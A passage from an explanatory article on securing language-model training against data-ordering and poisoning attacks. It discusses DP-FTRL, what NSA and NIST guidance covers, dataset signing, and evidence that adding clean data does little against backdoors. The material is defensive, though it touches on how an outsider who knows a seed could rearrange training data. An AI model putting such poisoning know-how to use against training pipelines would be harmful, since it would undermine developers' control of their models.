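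Developers who can't keep the batches hidden can use DP-FTRL, which Ponomareva and colleagues recommend when a training system can't guarantee random sampling. DP-FTRL adds noise that is correlated from one update to the next, so some of it cancels out over time. Its guarantee holds for any data order, as long as each example appears a limited number of times.

### What official guidance covers

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, doesn't mention shuffling, seeds or random number generators. Its closest advice is for websites such as Wikipedia, whose snapshots an attacker can anticipate. It suggests capturing the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for somebody to review them. NIST's catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists tampering with the random number generator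 under the category "source code control", which doesn't cover an outsider who only knows the seed.

Several of the NSA recommendations would still support the remedies above. The agencies want developers to sign datasets when they collect them, keep a record of every change, and check the signature when a training run opens the data. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. The signature check would catch someone who swapped an example after the seed was drawn, but not someone who rearranged genuine examples on their way to the model. The agencies' general advice to secure the training pipeline does cover that.

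They also advise adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference, which gives developers little reason to rely on this defense against backdoors.
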